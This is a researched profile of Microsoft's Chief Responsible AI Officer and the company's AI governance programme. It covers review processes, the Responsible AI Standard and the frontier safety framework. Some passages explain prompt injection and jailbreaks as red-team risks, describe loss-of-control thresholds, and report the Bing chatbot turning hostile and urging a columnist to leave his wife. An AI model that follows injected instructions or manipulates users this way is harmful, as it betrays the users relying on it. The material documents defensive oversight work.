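# Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer

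## Crampton's career and the office at Microsoft

Natasha Crampton is a New Zealand lawyer who leads Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The office writes the company's rules for building and using artificial intelligence and oversees special reviews of the uses most likely to harm people. Crampton has run it since 2019 and is Microsoft's first Chief Responsible AI Officer. The industry uses the term "responsible AI" loosely. In her 2023 Microsoft blog post, *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, Crampton defined it as the steps the company takes to make sure its AI systems uphold its own AI principles.

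Most public information about those steps comes from Microsoft's own yearly reports, blog posts, training material and official biographies. Journalists' interviews with Crampton add dates, some detail and an occasional contradiction.

### From Auckland to Redmond

Crampton comes from Auckland, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. *Natasha Crampton* (2024), a speaker biography on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists a law degree with honours and a commerce degree with a major in information systems, both from the University of Auckland. The biography reads like text that Microsoft supplied.

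The same biography lists her specialities in private practice as copyright, privacy, and internet safety and security, but names no firms. Scoop's *Natasha Crampton appointed legal counsel for Microsoft* (2011), a reprint of Microsoft's announcement of 31 May 2011, names two. Crampton had spent some years as an associate at Mallesons Stephen Jaques, which worked for Microsoft in Australia, and had then moved to Hudson Gavin Martin in New Zealand, where she specialised in litigation. LawFuel's *The Visionary New Zealand Lawyer Leading Microsoft's Ethical AI Revolution*, a trade-press profile that draws on an interview in the *New Zealand Herald*, adds a third firm, Simpson Grierson, but gives no dates for her time there.

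Microsoft already knew Crampton when it hired her, because she had worked extensively on Microsoft matters, from commercial licensing to anti-piracy, at both of the firms named in the announcement. Jeff Bullwinkel, then the company's legal director for the Asia Pacific region, said he and Crampton had worked together for years. Computerworld New Zealand's *Microsoft appoints legal counsel* also reported the appointment, but it mostly quoted the company's statement and so adds little independent support. The new post covered commercial transactions and litigation. It started in Auckland and, under the plan Microsoft announced, would move to Sydney later that year.

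She stayed with the Australian and New Zealand subsidiaries for seven years, from mid-2011 to about 2018. The official biographies describe her work as helping "highly regulated customers", organisations that must satisfy a regulator before handing their data and computing to an outside supplier, move to the cloud. LawFuel reports that Crampton then moved to Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, to work on strategy, became senior attorney for AI, research and human rights, and later rose to vice-president. During this period she was also lead counsel to the Aether Committee, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on responsible AI.

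IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, based on an interview with Crampton, gives the most exact date for when she began heading the Office of Responsible AI, July 2019. It also dates the office's creation to 2018, but Crampton's own 2023 post and the committee that helped set up the office both give 2019, so 2019 is the safer date. She was still in post on 1 September 2026, the date of an article listed under her name and title on the *Responsible AI* page of Microsoft's policy blog.

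### A lawyer's training in an engineering company

Crampton described her job as having two parts in Business Insider's *I'm an attorney who became Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer*, an essay told to a reporter. She said the inward-facing part means working "side-by-side" with engineering, sales and research teams so that they uphold the company's principles as they build. The outward-facing part is contributing to the debate about new laws, norms and standards. This has included serving in a personal capacity on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, according to UN Global Compact's *Natasha Crampton*.

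Crampton makes rather modest claims for legal training itself. Business Insider's *Workers Explain How They Pivoted to AI-Related Jobs* (2026) reports that she always worked on technological issues, even in the strictly legal phase of her career, for instance by helping Microsoft draft contracts. She advises people from other fields to start by using the technology. She thinks many technical skills can be learned, and that "a huge amount of the value" lies where technical knowledge meets the social sciences. This is career advice, and it offers little evidence of how a lawyer would handle a difficult product.

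In the IT Pro interview, Crampton gives the example of facial recognition, which Microsoft sells as a building block. Microsoft provides the technology that matches one face with another, and the customer adds the cameras, the database, the people and the processes. Whether the finished system treats anyone badly depends on all of these, so Crampton considers accountability between the parties as important as the component. The problem would be familiar to a lawyer who had spent years on licences and cloud contracts, which set out who is responsible for what. She concluded that Microsoft, which used to talk mainly about what its technology could do, now had to tell customers about its limitations.

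Some of the programme's most lawyerly features, however, predate her leadership. A committee that reviews sensitive cases considers precedent from its earlier decisions, much as a court would. The criteria for sending cases to it date from 2017, when Crampton was apparently still in the Australian and New Zealand business. She inherited this review process from Aether and made it into a department.

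### Aether and the six principles

IT Pro traces the programme to the failure of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within days users had it repeating hateful messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. About three months later Satya Nadella, the chief executive, argued in a *Slate* essay that people and AI could coexist if developers worked under strict safeguards.

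Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, founded the Aether committee in 2016 with Brad Smith, the company's president, and has chaired it, according to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website. IT Pro gives the founding date as 2017, which the history describes as the committee's first year. The name stands for AI, ethics and effects in engineering and research. Members came from engineering, sales and research, and specialist working groups did much of the detailed work.

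Aether helped to develop and refine the principles on which the rest of the programme depends. A Microsoft document traces them to *The Future Computed*, a book that the company released in 2018. There are six, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's internal IT projects, defines them roughly as follows:

- Fairness: AI systems should treat all people equitably, including in how they allocate opportunities, resources and information.
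- Reliability and safety: they should work well for people in different conditions, even ones for which nobody designed them.
- Privacy and security: they should be secure and respect privacy by design.
- Inclusiveness: they should empower and engage everyone, whatever a person's background or abilities.
- Transparency: people should be able to understand correctly what a system can do.
- Accountability: people should answer for AI systems and stay in control of them.

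Hardly anyone would object to these principles, but that also makes them weak as rules. An engineer choosing between two versions of a product will not find the answer in the word "fairness". IT Pro called the principles "fairly vague" and pointed out that Aether could only advise. It could not make or enforce policy. Its working group on sensitive uses took new or difficult cases to the full committee, and if a question remained open, Aether presented the options and their trade-offs to Microsoft's senior leadership.

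Microsoft's remedy was the Office of Responsible AI, which took over several of Aether's functions in 2019. These included the review of Sensitive Uses, meaning uses of AI that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. The office's staff and Aether's experts also wrote the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that turns the principles into requirements. Crampton described the office to IT Pro as "the governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether.

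Aether continued to provide expert advice. Horvitz's history describes studies in which a group drawn from across the company spends weeks or months on one new technology and reports to senior leadership. Two of them examined GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the product teams guidance months before general availability. A 2019 project on certifying the origin of photographs and videos led to a partnership with the BBC, CBC and the *New York Times*, and later to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body whose standard many camera makers, publishers and technology companies now support. The coalition is visible outside Microsoft, but the only evidence for the influence of the Copilot and GPT-4 studies is the account of Horvitz, Aether's chair.

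### Who decides what

A Microsoft training course for other organisations divides the work of Crampton's office into four functions. The office sets company-wide rules and defines who is responsible for what; prepares staff, customers and partners to follow responsible AI practices; manages the review of Sensitive Use cases; and works on public policy. Amanda Craig Deckard leads the public policy team, according to Microsoft's *Amanda Craig Deckard*. Mike Jackson is head of AI governance, enablement and legal.

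The Responsible AI Council ranks above the office in influence. Crampton wrote in 2023 that Nadella had supported its creation and that Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, chaired it together. It then brought together people from research, policy and engineering, including Aether and Crampton's office, and the senior business managers who had to put the rules into effect. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes quarterly oversight meetings and says the members are corporate vice-presidents from every area of the business. Crampton called the meetings "challenging and refreshing" and conceded that progress on hard problems "is not always linear".

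Each vice-president on the Council has division-level leaders who put policy changes into practice, and below them is a network of "champions" inside the product groups. According to the training course, managers nominate the champions, who do this work on top of a full-time job. They spread knowledge of the principles, help colleagues apply the required practices, and refer difficult questions and possible Sensitive Uses to more senior staff. Microsoft wants them to concentrate on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". In the company's own IT division they now have a firmer role and review each project's Impact Assessment, the document in which a team sets out early on whom a system affects and what harm it could do. This arrangement involves someone who knows the product from the start, but the first reviewer usually works for the part of the company that wants it released. Employees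 can also raise concerns under the whistleblower policy, which Microsoft has updated to cover AI.

Crampton has defended this spread of responsibility as a deliberate choice. She wrote in 2023 that Microsoft had learned that a single team or discipline would not meet its objectives, and that it had copied the model it already used for privacy, security and accessibility. Nearly 350 people at the company then worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of another job. LawFuel mistakenly describes all 350 as Crampton's team, but they worked in policy, engineering, research, sales and other parts of the company.

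Although the post promised more hiring, it also confirmed that Microsoft had closed its Ethics & Society team, whose early work Crampton credited with helping the programme get to where it was. Some members had moved to user research and design teams, and the company then wound down the rest of the team, which affected seven people. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) highlighted this confirmation. Crampton's reason for the closure was that specialists do more good inside product teams than in a separate group. That may be right, but a separate group can disagree with a product team without working for its managers, and Crampton does not address this objection in the post.

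### Where the office sits, and whether it can stop a product

Crampton said in print in May 2023 that she reported to Brad Smith. Microsoft's article on its internal IT projects says instead that the office reports "into the Microsoft Board of Directors". The 2026 report may explain the discrepancy. It says the company's responsible AI leaders regularly brief the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which keeps directors informed about the programme without making them Crampton's managers. Smith's position matters more in practice. He co-founded Aether, co-leads the Council and, on the 2023 account, is Crampton's superior, so the office has a short route to the top of the company but no comparable independence from the executives who run the business.

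The office's relation to the Trusted Technology Group, another Microsoft unit, is harder to establish. In June 2025 Crampton and Teresa Hutson, the group's corporate vice-president, shared the byline on Microsoft's blog post about its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). They also both signed the report's foreword. Crampton signed the 2026 foreword alone, and by October 2026 Jenny Lay-Flurrie was writing on the company's blog as a vice-president of the group. The joint signatures are evidence of shared work, but they do not establish whether Crampton's office belongs to the group or whether she ever reported to Hutson. The office's link with the legal department is also unclear. Lawyers lead the office and it has its own legal function, but that does not make it part of the department.

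Microsoft's descriptions agree that the Senior Leadership Team has the final say on stopping a product. The training course describes the team as the final decision-maker on "the most sensitive, novel, and significant" matters of AI development and deployment. IT Pro described the same process in the office's first year, with Aether and the office sorting cases and sending recommendations to the leadership team. Microsoft compares Crampton's office to a compass and says the Council has its hands on the steering wheel.

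Below that level, the office has more influence than the comparison implies. Microsoft stated in its filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that product teams must notify the office of certain uses and then go through additional governance steps. In the internal IT division, a project goes live only after it has cleared its requirements and reviews, and experts from the office take part in those reviews when the project involves generative AI or a sensitive use. Horvitz's history lists "potential gating", the possibility of holding a product back, among the functions of the Sensitive Uses committee, and reports that the committee's reviews have led Microsoft to decline some customer engagements and limit others.

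That is the strongest public claim that the system can lead to a refusal, and it comes from one of the system's founders, who named no customer and gave no count of cases. The headline figures in the 2026 report cover reviews carried out but not refusals. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that Crampton's office can delay a release, attach conditions to it and force a decision at a higher level. But under the published rules, Crampton appears unable to block a major product that Smith, Scott and Nadella wanted to ship.

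## How AI principles became rules for engineers

Microsoft launched the first Responsible AI Standard internally in autumn 2019. Crampton introduced the second version, which is public, in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, a June 2022 post on Microsoft's blog. She argued that product teams needed practical guidance, especially because laws had not caught up with AI.

Microsoft divides each principle into goals, which are outcomes a team must secure, and each goal into requirements, which are the steps the team must take to reach it. It then matches tools and practices, such as a software library for measuring fairness, to the requirements they help with. According to Microsoft's reference guide to the Standard, more than 30 scientists, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists wrote the text. Its structure is partly based on a model for putting AI ethics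 into practice that a German working group published in 2020.

The version Microsoft (2022) released has 17 goals. Accountability takes up five pages, while the privacy, security and inclusiveness goals each get about a sentence pointing to an existing company standard or policy.

### Accountability, from principle to required step

The five accountability goals require teams to assess a system's impact, identify uses that could do serious harm, show that the system is fit for its purpose, manage its data properly and keep people in control of it.

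The first of these goals requires an Impact Assessment. A team must complete it early, "typically when defining the product vision and requirements", and obtain the required approvals before development starts. The team must review it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. In Microsoft's template, the team explains how the system will solve the problem behind each intended use. It then lists everyone with a stake in that use and the possible benefits and harms to each of them. The guide to the template also covers how ready the technology is, how complex the task is and what role people play.

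The goal on human control requires the team to name the people who will operate, troubleshoot and oversee the system. The team must design the interface, alerts and training material so that these people know, among other things, "when and how to override, intervene, or interrupt the system". These people must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The team then chooses how to test whether they can do all this in realistic conditions, sets release criteria and runs the test on a near-final version. The goal comes with guidelines for human-AI interaction and a recommendation to let user researchers design the tests.

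If the system misses its criteria, the team must consult the reviewers and write a plan for how "the gap will be managed until it can be closed". A failed test does not stop a release by itself. The team also sets its own criteria, because Microsoft gives no minimum score for human oversight. This is defensible, since no single score would suit every AI system the company makes. But it means the 2022 Standard mostly requires teams to provide evidence and arguments, and how strict it is in practice depends on the people who read them.

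If evidence shows that a system is not fit for an intended use, its team must either remove that use from customer materials and warn current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. Teams that sell platform services, which other people build into their own software, must also publish a Transparency Note describing the service's capabilities, limitations, intended uses and accuracy, and review the note every year.

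### What speech recognition taught Microsoft about testing

Crampton's post illustrated the Standard with products that had fallen short, including speech-to-text technology. She described a March 2020 academic study that found systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, matches her description. It tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, using 19.8 hours of audio matched for age and gender. The average word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong, was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system made the fewest errors but still had a wide gap, with rates of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers. The average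 gap was just as large when people from both groups spoke identical phrases, so the researchers traced it to the part of the software that interprets sounds.

Crampton conceded that Microsoft's pre-release testing "had not accounted satisfactorily for the rich diversity of speech". The company brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied recordings, which raised the problem of how to approach communities respectfully.

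The Standard's first fairness goal follows the same sequence. A team identifies the groups that might get worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, and checks whether its data represent them. It chooses its own limit on the difference in performance between groups, and can also choose a minimum level of performance for all of them. After testing, it reconsiders the design where the system falls short and tells customers about any disparities that remain. Microsoft admits that "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs" and tells the team to consult its attorney. Crampton's account is good evidence that the study influenced the rules, but she gave no later error rates, so it does not show how much the product improved.

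### Azure Face and the question of validity

Azure Face is a facial analysis service that developers can build into their own software. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it was retiring the features that inferred emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It also restricted its facial recognition services to approved customers and uses, as it had already done with its synthetic voice product.

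The argument about emotion mainly concerned validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The software takes a facial expression and returns a label such as "angry". Crampton wrote that scientists do not agree on how to define emotions, and that inferences from faces may not hold across uses, regions and demographic groups. She also cited privacy. If the labels do not match what people feel, a higher score on a set of labelled photographs does not fix the problem. A fairness test might also miss it, since a system could be equally wrong about everyone. The relevant rule is therefore the fit-for-purpose goal, which requires a team to document how well each model's output "represents the concept it is intended to represent".

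This argument is much weaker for the other features. People agree on what a beard is, and a person's age is a fact. Crampton explained her reasons only for emotion. In a companion post, Sarah Bird, then a product manager for Azure AI, gave a different reason for the rest, which was that customers could use such predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

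Bird also wrote in the post that Microsoft would still use the capabilities in controlled accessibility scenarios, such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. This is consistent with Crampton's wording, which ruled out "open-ended API access", meaning letting any developer call the feature from any program.

### Why agents strained the 2022 rules

Microsoft added a set of requirements for generative AI in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it issued further guidance on systems that remember users, operate computers or act with increasing independence. It had written the 2022 text with narrower products in mind. That text suits speech-to-text well because a team can count the transcription errors for each intended use.

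An agent is harder to describe in this way. A user types a request, and the software chooses the steps, reads files, calls other programs and perhaps remembers the result for next time. The list of intended uses becomes very long, and the underlying model's error rate is a poor guide to what will happen. Microsoft says in its 2026 transparency report that risk increasingly depends on how models and tools fit together, what they are allowed to do, how memory changes their behaviour and how one action leads to another.

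Suppose a model summarises email well, a separate tool sends email reliably, and each passes its own test. Once a developer connects them, a stranger can send a message with hidden instructions that the model follows and the tool carries out. This is a prompt injection attack, and neither test would have found it.

The older rules were of some use for agents because they applied to whole systems as well as models, and required monitoring after release and a plan for switching features off. But they had no separate set of requirements for permissions, memory or chains of actions.

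### The rebuilt Standard

Microsoft rebuilt the Standard in 2025-26 with help from more than 80 employees across over 30 teams, and analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws in the process. Microsoft's September 2026 blog post *Responsible AI in 2026* summarises the result. A team's obligations now depend on whether Microsoft develops the technology or only deploys it, and on where the technology sits in a product.

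The Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, including systems made for particular customers. The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft takes another company's AI application and gives it to employees or uses it in Microsoft's websites and products. A deployer usually knows less than the developer about how the application works, so the team has to study the developer's documentation, assess the risks in its own setting, monitor the application and inform users. The team cannot deploy the application if the use falls into a restricted category.

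The Developer Chapter has three layers:

- Models, such as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1.
- Platform services, with which customers build and manage their own applications and agents.
- Applications, the products that people use directly.

Agentic features can appear in any layer, so agents do not have a layer of their own. Microsoft divides the requirements into two types. Core requirements always apply within a layer, beginning with a duty to "know" the technology by identifying which of its features or uses need extra checks. Scenario requirements apply only in specific cases, such as frontier models, agents and sensitive interactions. This lets Microsoft update its rules for agents without revising the rest.

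The Sensitive Interactions Policy, one set of scenario requirements, covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation that carries over between sessions. Teams must use techniques to prevent human-like behaviour and set boundaries that help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with stronger safeguards for young people. Measures in consumer products include content filters, prepared responses to talk of suicide or self-harm, and age-based access controls. These requirements are in tension with the appeal of a friendly assistant that remembers its user. Microsoft's public summary does not define how human-like is too human-like, which a product team would need to know.

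Microsoft published the full text of its 2022 Standard but appears to have released only descriptions of the new one. Outsiders cannot check, for example, whether a team may still release an agent that misses its criteria as long as the team writes a plan.

### One agent, layer by layer

Copilot Cowork is an agent inside Microsoft 365 Copilot that sends emails, schedules meetings and manages calendars on request. Microsoft built it, so the Developer Chapter applies. Under the general scheme, any Microsoft model it uses has its own core requirements, as do any platform services that supply things like permissions and activity logs. Cowork is an application, and the case study in the 2026 report focuses on the application layer.

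Cowork's agentic features triggered a Sensitive Use review. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which deliberately tries to make systems misbehave, and identified the main risks as prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), harmful content and unreliable results. The product team then built tests for these risks and for whether Cowork stayed on task.

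Several of the controls limit what Cowork can do even when the model makes a mistake. It can reach only the data and functions its user can already access. It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It also flags suspected injection attempts, labels its output as AI-assisted and refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft offered Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and released it generally in June, with an application card that serves much the same purpose as a Transparency Note.

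These controls suit an agent better than a target error rate would. But the exception for prior permission is a weak point, because someone who tells Cowork to answer a batch of emails may have approved messages that nobody has written yet. Microsoft reports that its tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but it gives no scores and does not say what it was comparing against.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

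The Standard covers all of Microsoft's AI. The company has a separate policy for dangers posed by the capabilities of its most advanced models, which grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other developers made in May 2024. The scenario requirements for models now direct teams to that policy's expectations.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracked three capabilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping them carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks; and completing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research. The 2026 framework added loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation, which distorts people's behaviour or beliefs at scale.

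Microsoft first screens models with benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, software engineering and tool use. It runs these at several points before deployment and repeats them at least every six months. If a model performs at the frontier, testers assess it more deeply and try to bring out its full ability, for example by training it further or connecting it to tools. They rate each capability as low, medium, high or critical. For autonomy, the levels are roughly as follows.

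| Level | What the model can do alone | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software jobs that take a person under an hour | Deployment under the ordinary programme |
| Medium | Software jobs of a few hours, with human help on complex errors | Deployment under the ordinary programme |
| High | Several days' worth of general work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Further review and safeguards; security against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
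| Critical | The whole of AI research and development, at a fraction of the human cost | Further review and safeguards; the highest level of security |

Microsoft may release a model rated high or critical only after safeguards have lowered its rating to medium or low. The company promises to pause development and deployment if the safeguards cannot do this. The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. Crampton reviews any change to the framework's practices before Microsoft adopts it.

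The two newest capabilities have no thresholds yet. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept, so it has not published the level at which loss of control would count as "high" and trigger the safeguards.

The 2025 version required Microsoft to repeat its deeper assessment of a model at least every six months, but the 2026 revision requires this only after a material change in the model's risk. Microsoft also dropped automatic screening for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It now screens models that fall under frontier AI laws in the EU, California and New York, as well as models it has heavily fine-tuned. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That is hard to reconcile with the new assessment timetable, unless Microsoft's practice already differed from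 its 2025 text.

### How outsiders scored it

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies for SaferAI, a group that rates AI risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases like "may consider". Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, the median. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%.

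Microsoft scored 28% for treating risks, 25% for governance, 13% for analysing risks and 7% for identifying them, which tied for the lowest score in that area. It had the best marks of the twelve for naming the people responsible for each risk and for involving internal audit, but got zero for processes to discover unknown risks before release and for procedures to escalate incidents.

The totals are low partly because of the yardstick chosen, as even a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 54%. Microsoft's middling rank is more informative, but it covers only written commitments. Stelling and colleagues did not examine what the companies do in practice or whether their procedures are any good.

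They also evidently scored the 2025 version, because their assessment period closed before February 2026. The current text would probably do better on identifying risks, because Microsoft now describes open-ended red teaming and how it models specific threats. It could do worse on testing frequency, where the old six-month rule earned 75%. The July 2026 grades in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) cannot confirm either prediction, because Microsoft is not among the nine developers they cover.

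## How products are reviewed before release, and where review was disputed

A Microsoft team that wants to release an AI product first answers a few factual questions about it. Software uses the answers to estimate the product's risk and sends the team the requirements that apply. Microsoft says in its 2026 transparency report that this helps non-experts understand early how risky their product is. The process also depends on what the builders say about their own work, and the company has added quality checks to increase its confidence in the risk estimates.

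### Testing and red teaming

The team then measures the risks it has identified, and much of this work is automated. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, one AI model simulates a hostile user in conversations with the product, while another grades the replies against policies written by human experts. This gives the share of replies that contain harmful material. Staff compare the grades with human judgements and adjust the grading model where the two differ.

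This method can produce useful before-and-after figures. Testers found that one of Microsoft's small Phi-4 models inferred personal traits, such as personality or country of origin, from a speaker's voice in 27% of test prompts. After the team added an instruction not to do so, the rate fell to 0.4%. But such figures are reliable only if the responses are marked accurately, and Microsoft reports that its researchers have found "significant validity gaps" in the use of AI models as judges and in common red-teaming metrics. In 2026, Microsoft released an open-source testing framework that draws on their work.

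Red teaming relies more on human ingenuity. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and it works independently of the product teams. It began with security and now also looks for harm to people using a product normally, such as stereotyped content. It concentrates on the riskiest systems, and other product teams do their own red teaming with its tools and advice. It ran just over 100 operations in 2025, too few for most releases to have had their own. Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms that test for general AI risks, and it lets government institutes examine some of its models.

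### The Sensitive Use review

A team must notify the Office of Responsible AI if the foreseeable use or misuse of its product could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft calls these Sensitive Uses. Its examples of the three are, in order, a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare, safety alerts in a factory, and computer vision in public places that could restrict freedom of assembly.

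This review often begins well before testing is complete. The team behind Copilot for Security, a tool for cybersecurity analysts, submitted its product early in development. The reviewers include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists. They take the hardest cases to a Sensitive Uses Panel, which has further experts in fields such as human rights and privacy. They then set requirements specific to each product, which often go beyond the Responsible AI Standard.

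Some uses do not reach this stage of review. In its filing with the OECD, Microsoft distinguishes sensitive uses from "restricted uses", which the office defines and updates periodically.

Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiology report, is an example of the requirements that can follow from a review. The main danger was a draft that did not match the radiologist's findings. The feature is therefore off by default, and a draft cannot enter a patient's record until a radiologist has reviewed and signed it. Microsoft first tried it on 40,000 reports by more than 100 radiologists. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. These rates are encouraging, but they do not measure accuracy, because a busy radiologist might approve a wrong draft. Microsoft says such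 over-reliance is a frequent concern in its health reviews.

### Custom Neural Voice

Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real speaker's. AT&T used it to let shoppers talk to Bugs Bunny, and the insurer Progressive used it for Flo, the character in its advertisements. Crampton acknowledged in her June 2022 post on the Microsoft blog that it was also easy to imagine people using it to impersonate speakers and deceive listeners.

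The Sensitive Use review led Microsoft to restrict which customers could use the service, set out acceptable uses in a Transparency Note and a code of conduct, and add technical checks to help ensure that the speaker takes an active part in creating the voice. These checks are meant to prevent customers from simply supplying someone else's recordings.

The last of these controls deals with consent but does little to protect listeners, because an actor can willingly lend a voice to a misleading message. The limits on customers and uses have to cover that risk. Crampton wrote that the controls had "helped protect against misuse", but she gave no figures for rejected customers or detected abuses.

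Microsoft then applied similar controls to facial recognition. After a transition period for existing customers, it limited access to customers and partners it manages directly, narrowed the permitted uses to a fixed list and added technical controls. Both services were still under limited access in 2025. Microsoft's rules barred customers from using Custom Neural Voice to impersonate political figures in misleading ways and required government agencies to meet strict criteria before using facial recognition.

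Restricting the customer list does not work for a product meant for everyone. When Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant a voice in October 2024, the Sensitive Uses team coordinated red teaming by internal and external groups. The product team then added a mechanism that blocks speech if it differs too much from the voices users can choose.

### What the figures leave out

Microsoft has published three transparency reports, but it has changed what it counts, which makes them hard to compare.

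| Report | Sensitive Use submissions | Generative AI cases | AI Red Team operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 300 in 2023; over 900 since 2019 | — | — |
| 2025 | — | Over 1,300 in 2024 | 67 in 2024 |
| 2026 | Over 450 from July 2025 to June 2026; over 1,900 since 2019 | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 100 in 2025 |

The 2025 report gave no total for Sensitive Uses, but the other two reports allow a rough estimate. If the figure of 900 covers submissions through the end of 2023, about 550 more arrived in the following eighteen months, or around 370 a year. Sensitive Use cases would then have grown at a fairly steady pace, while the number of generative AI reviews almost doubled.

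Generative AI accounted for nearly 70% of Sensitive Use cases in 2023 and 77% in 2024. By 2025-26, more than 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% involved systems Microsoft was building for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences.

Microsoft's 2026 report does not include the number of products that reviewers rejected or made a team change, so its totals do not show how often a review changes anything. Microsoft also calls the same cases "submissions" in one place and "reviews" in another, so it is unclear whether reviewers had finished with all of them.

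The case studies do include real changes to products. While testing its MAI-Image-1 image generator, Microsoft found that the model could put children in a picture when the user had only asked for "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the child-safety filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. But Microsoft went on to release all the products in the case studies, so the best public evidence of refusals is still Eric Horvitz's brief account.

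### Bing's chatbot before and after launch

The programme's first very public test was the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Crampton told Alice Chambers of the trade magazine *Technology Record* that Microsoft received the model in the summer of 2022 and "straightaway" assembled a group of testers. They probed the raw model to learn its abilities and limits, and their findings helped the company choose which safeguards to add.

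Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which it became hostile or emotional. In the best-known conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model and draw it into a tone the company had not intended. It then limited users to five questions per conversation and fifty a day, and later relaxed these limits.

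About six months of testing had not prepared Microsoft for what some users would see in the first two weeks. The company had released the chatbot in stages because it expected to learn from real use, and it responded quickly. But the chatbot failed in long, personal conversations, which people were always likely to have with it.

Crampton described the preparation to Chambers. In her May 2023 post on the Microsoft blog, she mentioned the new Bing only as a product for which the company had written transparency documents, and did not discuss how the chatbot had behaved. A year later, in its first transparency report, Microsoft described a standing instruction for the chatbot to answer in a helpful tone and cite its sources. The report also recommended releasing products to a small group first, to be "confident the application is behaving in the intended way" before more people used it.

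### The test in India

In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 with an unreleased form of GPT-4. He had heard that the company did so without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that was supposed to review such releases.

Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. It later confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4, and said the board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them afterwards.

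This is the clearest known case of Microsoft bypassing a review, because the company eventually confirmed the main point. The allegation was about the joint board, and it does not establish whether Crampton's office knew of the tests or had any power over them. The false denial is also troubling, because either the people answering for Microsoft did not know what the Bing team had done, or the company's records were poor enough to mislead them.

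Microsoft has since reported broader checks, saying that in 2024 its AI Red Team tested every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service. But that covers models offered to customers, and does not show whether a small live experiment inside a search engine would now need approval first.

### The end of the Ethics & Society team

A month after the Bing launch, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023), published in the technology newsletter Platformer, reported that the company had closed its Ethics & Society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, but Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* reported that it had seven by the time it closed.

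The Ethics & Society team belonged to Microsoft's AI organisation and was separate from Crampton's office. The office wrote principles and rules, and the team helped designers and engineers apply them. A former employee, quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs*, said product staff would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. The team explained how, and wrote rules for areas the office had not covered. It had also warned the company about possible misuse of OpenAI's technology.

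The dispute is mainly about why Microsoft cut its AI ethics team. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, summarised Platformer's account that Microsoft did so to get OpenAI's models to customers faster, under pressure from Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott. Scott also co-chaired the Responsible AI Council. If the account is right, one of the two executives overseeing responsible AI was pressing for speed at the expense of a team that worked on it.

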